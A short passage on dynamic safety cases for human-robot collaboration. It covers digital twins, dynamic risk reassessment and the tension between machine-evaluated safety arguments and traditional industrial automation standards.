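Buysse and colleagues suggest adding a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real system, to reduce uncertainty and widen coverage, though they acknowledge that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce. For a collision model, the twin would need the same fresh measurements as any other model of the cell. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) take a related approach in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, reassessing risk as conditions change. A more cautious doctoral project, listed by the Flemish research portal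 FRIS, keeps a safety engineer in charge of re-evaluating the claims and choosing what to do, with a digital twin as an aid.

Adler and Feth, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, point out that having machines evaluate safety arguments themselves conflicts with traditional standards in industrial automation. Factories usually protect people with dedicated devices that process sensor data in a fixed way. A scanner that stops the robot whenever the layout differs from the approved one would fit that practice, but software that approves its own new collision model and restarts the robot would not.
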